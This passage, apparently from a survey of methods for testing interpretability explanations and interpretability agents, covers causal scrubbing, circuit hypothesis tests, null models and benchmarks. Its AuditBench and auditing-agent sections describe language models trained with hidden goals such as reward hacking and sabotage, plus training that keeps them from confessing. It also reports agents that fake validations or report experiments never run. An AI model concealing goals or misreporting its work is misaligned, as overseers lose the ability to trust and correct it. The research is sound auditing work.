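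They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, which swaps the two measures, so the apology example would have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.69. By their definitions, the GPT-4 labels had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, meaning that the neurons did not activate on about a third of the texts that their labels covered, and the labels missed half of the texts that activated the neurons. The neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did on one about the Declaration of Independence. The labels were still far better than random ones, with an F1 score of 0.56 compared with 0.

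These labels could score above 0.8 in simulation because of how OpenAI chose the texts. The score used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only a text that contains "2001" can expose the mistake. If one text in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts will is:

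1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

The false half of the label therefore goes undetected 99.5% of the time. A test that samples directly from the texts the label covers would include "2001" in about half of them.

Later scoring methods use held-out texts but don't always select hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score in SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. A language model describes a feature from examples, then predicts which unseen texts activate it, and the score is the share of correct predictions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a similar score with ten active and ten silent texts per neuron. The neurons of its sparse network averaged 0.866, compared with 0.565 to 0.667 for ordinary dense networks. The comparison is useful, but the silent texts include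 hard negatives only by chance. The method also picks active texts in proportion to activation strength, so it seldom tests weak activations, which are often the messiest.

Held-out texts can refute a claim about when a component is active. But a wrong explanation passes if it makes the same predictions as the correct one on every text in the test. For example, if all the Portuguese texts are about Portugal and none of the others are, the test can't show whether the component responds to the language or the topic.

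### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions to test whether a model uses the information a neuron carries. For example, the model completes the base prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the neuron carries the year, replacing its activation on this prompt with its activation on the source prompt "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

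An interchange intervention is activation patching with a stricter standard for success: the model must give the exact answer the explanation predicts. If the explanation predicts 2001 and the patched model answers 2017 or produces nonsense, the neuron clearly affects the output, but the explanation has failed. A wrong explanation would seldom predict the exact year, so false passes should be rare. They are more common on a task with only two possible answers, where any disruption may produce the predicted one. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

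Huang and colleagues measured this accuracy for groups of neurons on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the relevant concept, such as locations, and patched the top-ranked neurons together. On most tasks, these neurons did no better than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by their number labels did better than random ones, but much worse than those chosen by a simple ranking that favoured neurons active on the relevant words and inactive on others.

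Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so one neuron's failure to change it could simply mean that the model spreads the concept across many neurons. But the alternative ranking found groups of neurons that had large effects and that GPT-4's labels had missed.

Interchange interventions can refute a claim about what information a component passes on. A false claim can still pass this test because of the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also points out that two incompatible explanations can both have high accuracy.

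### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes the information that a component supposedly carries, and the explanation predicts a new output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that instead swaps activations the explanation treats as equivalent, which should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example. If a component detects whether the input is even, then replacing its activation with one from another even input should not affect the output.

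Replacing a head's activation with one from another prompt can show that "recipient head" is a false label for a previous token head in GPT-2 Small, which removing the head cannot show. The label implies that the head's output is the same for any two prompts with the same recipient. To test this, the agent replaces John with Peter throughout the Mary-and-John prompt, so that Mary still receives the drink. It saves the head's activation at the word "went" and puts it into the original prompt. Because the head carries information about the token before "went", the saved activation carries "Peter", which doesn't match the later "John" in the original prompt. The logit difference should therefore fall, whereas it would stay the same if the label were correct.

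The full procedure tests a whole explanation at once. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it, causal scrubbing replaces what passes along every connection in the network. If the explanation treats a connection as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. If the explanation includes the connection, the replacement comes from a random input that agrees on whatever the connection is supposed to carry. Researchers often summarise the result by how much of the model's performance survives:

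loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

Loss measures prediction error, and the random loss is the error when the replacements ignore the explanation. A high percentage of loss recovered can be misleading. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a loss of 0.1, the random loss is 3.0 and the scrubbed loss is 0.7. The loss recovered is (3.0 − 0.7)/(3.0 − 0.1), or 79%, but the scrubbed model is no better than one that always gives "yes" and "no" a 50% chance each, which would have a loss of 0.69.

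Causal scrubbing has exposed gaps in well-known explanations. Induction heads continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. The simple account is that they rely on previous-token heads and on the tokens themselves. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* found that the induction heads of one small model also use information from several other paths, although only a few positions in the text matter.

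Few explanations pass the full test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models with unusually few connections, which should make their circuits easier to understand. The paper concedes that even these circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and validates them with mean ablation instead. It argues that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a model into unnatural states will harm performance much more often than it helps. This argument is plausible for ordinary ablation, but less so when an agent searches for an intervention that gives a good result.

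A false explanation can pass causal scrubbing by claiming too much. If an agent says that a head carries the entire prompt, no two different prompts are equivalent, so the test can't swap anything. Conmy and colleagues note that ACDC treats every important component this way, so its circuits don't specify what the components compute. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that causal scrubbing can also fail to distinguish correlated features. For example, if the giver is always the second name in the test prompts, the explanations "tracks the repeated name" and "tracks the second name" allow the same swaps.

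*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks three formal tests, with causal scrubbing the most permissive and full causal abstraction the strictest. Causal abstraction also requires the output to change in the predicted way when a swap alters the relevant information. An agent can get much of the same benefit by running both swaps that preserve the relevant information and swaps that alter it. The claim that the head carries the entire prompt would pass causal scrubbing even if the head carried only one name, but an interchange intervention could show that the prompt's other details don't come from that head.

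### Statistical tests of a circuit

Swaps test what components do, but a circuit explanation also claims that a particular set of connections produces the model's behavior. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this claim into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They run a circuit alone by replacing the activations on every edge outside it, much as ACDC does. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", for example, the replacements come from a prompt in which the war starts in 1901, so almost any two-digit ending is possible.

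They began with three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the intact model's scores. If the two still rise and fall together, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
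- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters by chance, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its edges and measure the change.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that other researchers had built to follow known programs, and both passed all three tests, as they should. An induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The Mary-and-John circuit and the circuit for choosing a later year failed all three. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the model.

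A circuit can fail these tests and still be far better than chance, so the sufficiency test compares circuits with random ones. To pass, a circuit must match the full model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it must beat at least 96 of them. The Mary-and-John and year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges.

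Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less reliable. For both of these circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This strange result disappeared when removal meant setting activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from another prompt. An agent that judged a circuit only by how much its removal hurt performance could therefore reach a conclusion that depends on the removal method.

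Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one. Misses are more likely with small samples. If a circuit does better than the model on only 30% of inputs, which is clearly outside the allowed range, a standard 5% test would still pass it about 85% of the time with ten inputs, but only about 10% of the time with 200. An agent could therefore make a poor circuit look equivalent by testing it on too few prompts.

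These tests can refute the claim that a circuit is complete, or that it contains nothing unnecessary, but they can't refute the descriptions of its parts. An agent that found exactly the right edges but misdescribed what every head does would get the same results as one that described every head correctly.

### Random networks and random components

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers also run their whole analysis on a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism in question, for example because its weights are random. If the null model yields an equally good explanation, the original result is no evidence that the network learned the mechanism. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions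 that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

The paper turns this into a test. Let T be any score for the quality of an explanation, and let B be the number of null models:

p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the real network beats all 20 null models, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which just meets the usual 5% threshold. With 100 null models, p can be as low as 0.0099.

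One of the paper's experiments used probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The network was BERT, a Google language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Beating chance was therefore not good evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. A review's words already reveal much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a probe to find it.

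A null model can also strengthen a claim. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes on the model's initial representations of the place names already predicted location fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45. With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some information about location.

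In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated labels have the same problem. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder and tried to use those explanations to pick out the tokens that activate each feature.

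The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model. They were further apart in the smallest model, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference, so the result does not hold for every model. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. Scores then fell close to chance, which suggests that the high scores for random networks came from consistent patterns in the text.

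Explanations for a random network can be true. A feature in such a network may really be active on the word "stop", because the network passes on the difference between that word and others. But this would not show that the network had learned something about stopping. Heap and colleagues found that the range of tokens a feature responds to did distinguish random networks from trained ones. In random networks, each feature tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas in trained networks the features in later layers responded to a wider range. They argue that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found learned computation, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

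InterpAgent uses versions of the same scores to choose between explanations, so it could rank an explanation first even if it describes a pattern that would also appear in an untrained network.

The choice of null model determines what a researcher can conclude. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, randomising one block tests whether that block mattered, and shuffling the labels tests whether the analysis would find a pattern in any set of labels. For a claim about one attention head, the natural comparison is with other heads in the same trained model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends comparing the head with random heads and with others from the same layer, on data not used to choose it. The paper also warns about floor effects. If a model already performs at chance, removing a head can't lower its accuracy further, so the head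 may wrongly appear unimportant.

*Mechanist* compared its belief heads with 20 random sets, the smallest number that can reach the 5% threshold. Comparing components with a null model, as in this case, can show that they stand out but not what they do.

### Cost and use by current agents

The tests differ greatly in cost, and agents rarely use the more demanding ones.

| Test | Work needed | Use by agents |
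|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts with hard negatives | A few dozen texts | InterpAgent has to write 12 positives and 12 controls for each hypothesis |
| Interchange interventions | Two runs of the target model for each pair of prompts | HyVE has a tool for them, but the agent chooses whether to use it |
| Causal scrubbing | Many partial runs for each input | Not a required step in HyVE or InterpAgent |
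| Statistical circuit tests | 100 random circuits and up to 10,000 random edges in Shi and colleagues' study | Not a required step in HyVE, which receives its circuit from people |
| Null models | At least 20 repetitions for a 5% threshold | *Mechanist* used random heads, but HyVE and InterpAgent don't require a random network |

Causal scrubbing can take a lot of compute because it treats every path through the network separately. If information can take any of ten routes at each of five steps, there are 100,000 paths. Conmy and colleagues therefore call the method impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses. An agent can still apply it to a single head, as in the "recipient head" example.

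Null models often need less computation than they seem to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some, such as a random rotation of one layer's activations, need at most one run of the network. Repeating an agent's entire investigation takes more. At Parkhamchuk and Payne's price of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, 20 null investigations would cost about $8 to $34. Twenty of InterpAgent's cheapest runs would cost about 12 cents, although a random network would also need its own sparse autoencoder.

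Current evidence gives little reason to expect agents to run such tests unprompted. Claude Code skipped even basic interventions in about half of the tasks that Khan and colleagues gave it. A pipeline therefore has to require these tests and let the agent report that it found nothing. HyVE, if given a random component as a null test, would have to assign it a role even after all its hypotheses had failed.

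## How accurate the agents are when the answer is known

HyVE assigns every component a role even when all its tests have failed, so the usefulness of its reports depends on how often those roles are correct. To measure accuracy, researchers need models whose mechanisms or behaviours they already know. Some have built mechanisms into small transformers or trained hidden behaviours into chat models. Others have compared agents' explanations with circuits that people had worked out by hand.

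### Transformers compiled from programs

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. One operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Another selects positions and combines their values, as an attention head does. The transformer that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens comes from a program like this:

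```
is_x       = 1 where the token is "x", otherwise 0
prevs      = for each position, that position and all earlier ones
frac_prevs = average of is_x over prevs
```

For the input c, x, a, the values of is_x are 0, 1, 0 and the averages are 0, 1/2, 1/3. Tracr sets the weights so that the first MLP layer computes is_x exactly and an attention head one layer later computes the average exactly. An agent's explanation of the model can therefore be checked against the program.

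Compiled weights look nothing like trained weights. Khan and colleagues explain that InterpBench, a collection of test models, addresses this by retraining the compiled transformers using interchange interventions. For example, the network might process c, x, a, but receive the first MLP layer's activation at the second position from a run on c, a, a. The same swap in the program would change is_x to 0, 0, 0, so the output should become 0, 0, 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the program's after such swaps. It also penalises any effect from components outside the circuit.

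The retrained networks have weights and activations close to those of naturally trained models. Their components still perform the same roles, but a role can move from one component to another. In the running-fraction model, the averaging moved from head 0 to head 2, and InterpBench supplies a map that records the change.

Khan and colleagues used 84 of these models for their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of its 163 components back to the program, then gave it one of five role labels and a short description. Most of the circuits are tiny, averaging 1.94 components with a maximum of ten. Khan and colleagues then ran HyVE with four language models. HyVE takes one component at a time, observes it, forms a hypothesis about it and tests that hypothesis.

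| Language model | Role labels | Descriptions | Tasks | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The label score is the share of components with exactly the right label. Two LLM judges scored each description 0 if it was wrong, 0.5 if partly correct and 1 if correct, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. The task score is the share of models whose overall task the agent described correctly. The last column is the share of code executions that finished without an error.

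### Why labels score higher than descriptions

A label is easier to guess. In this benchmark, an MLP layer is always a mapper (which transforms the value at one position), a combiner (which merges several signals) or an indicator (which detects a property). An attention head is always an aggregator (which summarises several positions) or a router (which moves content between positions). Someone who knew only the most common role for each type could call every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator. Without running any experiments, this person would score:

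(72 + 32) / 163 = 0.64

Claude's score of 0.79 is about 42% of the way from this guess to a perfect score. Qwen's 0.67 is barely better than guessing, and its poor performance is much more obvious from its description score of 0.25.

A description can also be wrong in more ways than a label. HyVE correctly labelled the head in the running-fraction model as an aggregator, but earned only half the points for its description because it claimed the head attends mainly to "x" tokens. In another model, a head counts how many times each token has appeared so far. One agent wrongly described this head as preserving "local state" and sometimes copying in a weak signal from nearby.

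Strict grading also explains part of the difference. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the only judge, Claude's descriptions would have scored 0.68 instead of 0.58, an increase equal to about half the 21-point gap between Claude's labels and descriptions. The strict scores seem reasonable, since they agreed well with two people's ratings of a subset of the components. But a score of 0.59 could mean either that 59% of the descriptions were right and the rest wrong, or that 18% were right and the other 82% partly right.

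An agent can describe the task correctly, and so get a high task score, even if it has misunderstood the model's components. It sees five examples of inputs and outputs, and HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Gemini's lead over Claude on this measure is about seven tasks, though Gemini also led in three repeated runs on a smaller set.

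Causal testing contributed only modestly to these scores. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation loop, description scores fell by one to seven points. In such small, cleanly structured models, an agent can often guess a component's role from its activations. Running code successfully did not guarantee accurate descriptions either. Qwen ran a larger share of its code without errors than GPT-5.4 did, but its descriptions scored about half as well.

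### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

HyVE also tried to explain the Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers, which completes prompts such as "12+30+7=". This circuit does not come from a program, but other researchers had found a sparse set of the model's components that is enough for the task. Khan and colleagues chose ten components for HyVE to explain and worked out an answer key with their own interventions on 99 prompts.

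One head carries the first number to the end of the prompt. Cutting its connection to that number lowered accuracy from 100% to 10%. A main head and two backups carry the third number. Removing the first backup alone lowered accuracy by two points, but removing it once the main head was gone lowered accuracy from 75% to 41%. Four of the ten components barely matter. Khan and colleagues included them deliberately, because their outputs are related to the answer and could mislead an agent.

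Three people rated the explanations. Claude got eight components right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which often mistook correlation for causation, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

Gemini had the best description score on AgenticInterpBench, so success there did not carry over to Llama. InterpBench's training may help explain this, because it penalises any effect that components outside the circuit have on the output. This makes unused copies and backups less likely, so a component that carries a signal probably matters. That inference often fails in Llama. HyVE's standard instructions also tell the agent that every listed component is causally relevant, which is false for four of these ten.

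Ten components are too few for a precise estimate, since eight correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy between about 44% and 97%. The answer key is also less certain than a program would be. Khan and colleagues used much the same methods as the agent, including ablation, patching and the logit lens, so they could have missed the same things. In their answer key, one MLP layer helps with the arithmetic, but its output resembles neither the answer nor the sum of any two of the numbers. An agent could match this description without anyone knowing what the layer computes.

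### Hidden goals and auditing agents

Researchers can also train a behaviour into a model and ask an agent to find it. Human teams did this before agents did. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal, a form of reward hacking, and asked four teams who did not know the goal to investigate. Reward hacking means seeking high scores from a grading system in ways its designers did not intend. Three of the teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

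In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an investigating agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often, then checked it in conversation.

A single investigation by this agent found the hidden goal only 10% to 13% of the time, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. Pooling the findings of several investigations raised the success rate to 42%. If the investigations were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, then:

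chance that at least one of n succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ

The chance that at least one investigation reaches the right answer works out to 43% for four investigations and 75% for ten. An agent still has to distinguish that answer from the wrong ones.

Anthropic's other two auditing agents study behaviour. One writes tests for a given behaviour, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. These figures are higher than the investigator's, but the tasks are different, and writing a test for a known behaviour is much easier than discovering an unknown goal.

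### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made this kind of test repeatable. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that describe a fictional AI system with the behaviour.

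Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training to hide it, models trained on documents described their hidden behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. They therefore trained every model not to reveal its behaviour, in one of two ways. The milder training used only examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour. The stronger training, called KTO, also used revealing answers as examples of what to avoid, and reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

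The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if an LLM judge decided that any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target model with each of 13 tool sets.

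With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text outside the chat format. Two other tools that used a second model to write prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model, the same three techniques gave no improvement over chat. One reason is that the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never tried it.

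### What interpretability tools added to the audits

Five of AuditBench's tools gave the agent access to the target model's internals: SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The average effect of these tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model.

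| Behaviour taught with | Training against confession | Average effect on success, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, but they could make a large difference in individual cases. One group of models argues against AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the version trained with documents and the milder method, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features. The features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed the bias. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with a tool that didn't use the model's internals.

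A relevant feature did not always lead to the right hypothesis. Another target model writes code that passes its tests by hardcoding the expected answers. One of its SAE features was for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

Other tools misled the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues added a steering vector meant to make the target model more honest, and the success rate dropped to 22.3%. The steered models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Giving the agent transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing agent, also changed what it looked for. It found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down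 from 60.

AuditBench makes the agent look more reliable than it would be in practice. It allows ten guesses and does not penalise wrong ones, so a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. Every target model also has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small blind test that did include normal models. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified the three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and did not flag the two normal ones. This is encouraging, but someone who knew that three of the five were saboteurs would pick the right three by chance one time in ten. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, and the test did not measure how accurate the agent is without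 the person.

All these audits test whether an agent can find out what a model does. An agent can correctly report a bias against AI regulation without explaining which components produce it. AuditBench grades only the final guess, so the SAE feature may have been a useful clue even if it plays no part in the behaviour.

### Circuits that people had already explained

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent's explanations of individual components against published research on six tasks. In that research, people had grouped the components by function and described what they did. GPT-5 acted as judge and matched each of the agent's explanations to one of those descriptions.

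| Task | Target model | Components | Groups | Chance of a random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 17% |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 14% |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 50% |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 33% |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Tracking which box holds an object | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 25% |

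The agent often matched the published descriptions, though not consistently. It did about as well as the one-shot system. Haklay and colleagues point out that this comparison is based only on final answers, so the agent gets no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts.

The grading may also be too coarse to detect a better explanation. In the task about years, all eight attention heads belong to one group and all four MLP layers to the other, so a component's type is enough to determine its group. A judge that only chooses the closest description can also overlook serious errors. In one run, the agent studied a name mover head in GPT-2 Small and correctly reported that it promotes the recipient's name. But it also concluded that the head carries information about position and not about which name it is, whereas in the published account the head copies the name itself. The name mover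 description is still clearly the closest of the six descriptions.

### Memory and guesswork

Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could already produce some of the answers without running experiments. When it listed the Mary-and-John heads from memory, without web access, it gave the layer and number of every published head in five of the six groups. Its only mistake in those groups was adding two extra duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, was less accurate when recalling the circuit. It named two S-inhibition heads, but one was wrong and it missed three others.

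This kind of recall is hard to spot in an agent's reports. During the investigations, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. Its explanations were also imperfect, even though it could recite most of the answers when asked directly.

Educated guessing is harder still to rule out. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the task with objects in boxes, it said it did not know of the research. It then suggested that some heads link each object to its box, others find the box in the question, and later ones retrieve the object, which is broadly what the original research found. Such a simple task has only a few plausible solutions, so an agent can sound well informed before measuring anything.

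To test whether the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues added noise to the experimental results for the Mary-and-John task:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The experimental results are real at α = 0 and entirely shuffled at α = 1. Both systems' accuracy stayed almost the same until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply. Shuffling would have made no difference if the systems had only recited the published circuit, so the experimental results did affect their answers.

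The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because an agent could achieve it either by recovering the pattern from the data or by filling the gaps from memory. Suppose a head places 0.8 of its attention on the recipient's name. At α = 0.7, the name keeps 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while the shuffled copy puts 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on a random word. An agent with only one prompt would probably choose the wrong word. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves while the recipient's name always gets at least 0.24, so an agent that compares ten prompts could recover the pattern without relying on memory.

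A cleaner test would renumber the heads within each layer, which does not change the model's output. An agent that relied on the published numbers would then give wrong answers, while one that relied on its experiments would be unaffected.

### Mistakes in the published answers

The agent may not be wrong every time it disagrees with published research. Earlier research had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from a large general collection, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may still fit the head's behavior on the Mary-and-John prompts, which the original description was about, but it does not describe the head's usual behavior on general text.

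The problem is larger in LLaMA-7B, where the published research identifies 40 heads as fetching the correct object from its box. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most to the correct object on more than half the prompts. One head did so on 17%, and its output most strongly favored a wrong object on 66%. An agent that accurately reported this behavior could score lower for disagreeing with the published label.

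Because of these errors, an explanation can match the published research and be wrong, or differ from it and be correct, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy. Haklay and colleagues also propose a score based on swapping heads, which doesn't need a published answer.

### How far these models are from frontier models

The correct answers are most certain for the models in AgenticInterpBench, but these models are also the least like frontier models, the most capable ones in use. They perform small algorithmic tasks such as counting and sorting, and people tell the agent which one or two components to study. A frontier model uses the same components for many tasks, and the agent has no reliable list of which ones to study. An agent that mislabels a fifth of the components in the benchmark will probably make more mistakes on a frontier model.

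The published circuits come from models trained in the ordinary way, so in that respect they are more realistic than compiled programs. But the models are small and old, and the choice of tasks is biased because researchers publish a circuit when they have managed to explain it. These six tasks therefore probably have unusually clear mechanisms. The arithmetic task in Llama-3-8B has the same bias, but its backup mechanisms and misleading signals make it a better test than a compiled program of how agents would perform on a large model.

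AuditBench comes closest in size and use, since its target models are 70-billion-parameter chat models, but their hidden behaviours are less natural. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to create these behaviours changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal representations, so a behaviour that emerged gradually from broad training could be harder to find. They also found that tools that worked on one type of target model often failed on another, and nobody knows which type is most like a future frontier model.

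The agents in these tests are also not the strongest available. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are older than Claude Opus 5, which took part in SAEScientist-Bench, so current agents might score higher on AuditBench and the published circuits. A newer agent may also have read more of the published answers during training, which would raise its score without making it better at explaining an unfamiliar model.

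## Checking a finished investigation

Nobody knows in advance how an unfamiliar model works, so a reviewer has to judge an agent's conclusion from the records of the investigation: the plan, code, data and report. None of these is strong evidence alone, since an agent can write a convincing report about an experiment it never ran. A reviewer learns more by comparing them.

| What the reviewer compares | An error this can expose |
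|---|---|
| Report and code | The report describes an ablation that the code doesn't contain |
| Report and recorded results | The conclusion contradicts the measured effect |
| Plan and code | The agent replaced the planned method with an easier one |
| Recorded results and a fresh run | The result depends on a choice that the agent didn't report |
| Finding and a new model or dataset | The claim holds only where the agent tested it |

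In his talk, Tan described an agent that claimed to have validated a circuit. Its code only checked whether each component was on the list of components the agent had received at the start, so any circuit made from that list would have passed.

Some errors don't show up in the records, for example when an agent deletes a failed attempt. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) therefore calls for agents to submit their detours along with their final results, because the detours show whether an agent changed its hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it. Even a complete log, though, will omit any experiment the agent never thought of.

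### A reviewer that runs the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system built on Claude Code that reviews finished interpretability research. It marks each item on a 23-item checklist as a pass or a fail.

Nine items cover coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, and whether the main results come with error bars or significance tests. Another 11 cover reproducibility, including whether the code runs and computes what it should. The last three cover generalisability: whether the finding holds on a new model, whether it holds on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

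A fresh session of the same language model repeats the experiments to test whether the results are reproducible. This replicator receives the plan and an explanation of the code but not the report, so it can't copy the original conclusions. Another agent checks that the two sets of results match within 5% and whether the replicator relied on outside sources or on memory.

The generalisability test is more lenient. The agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset, and one confirming example is enough to pass. As with HyVE's three hypotheses per component, each extra attempt gives a false claim another chance to pass. Some checks were also shallow. For example, the agent might only check whether the early layers of a new model do roughly the same job, which the human reviewers considered insufficient.

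MechEvalAgent reviews every project three times, and an item passes only if all three runs pass it. If one run misses a certain fault 40% of the time, three independent runs all miss it only 6% of the time. But this rule also produces more false alarms. If each run wrongly fails a sound item 10% of the time, at least one of three independent runs does so 27% of the time. The runs are not truly independent, because the same model does all three and may miss the same fault each time. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, overall agreement with human reviewers rose to 89.4%, which suggests that the stricter rule produced false alarms.

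### Faults in 30 projects

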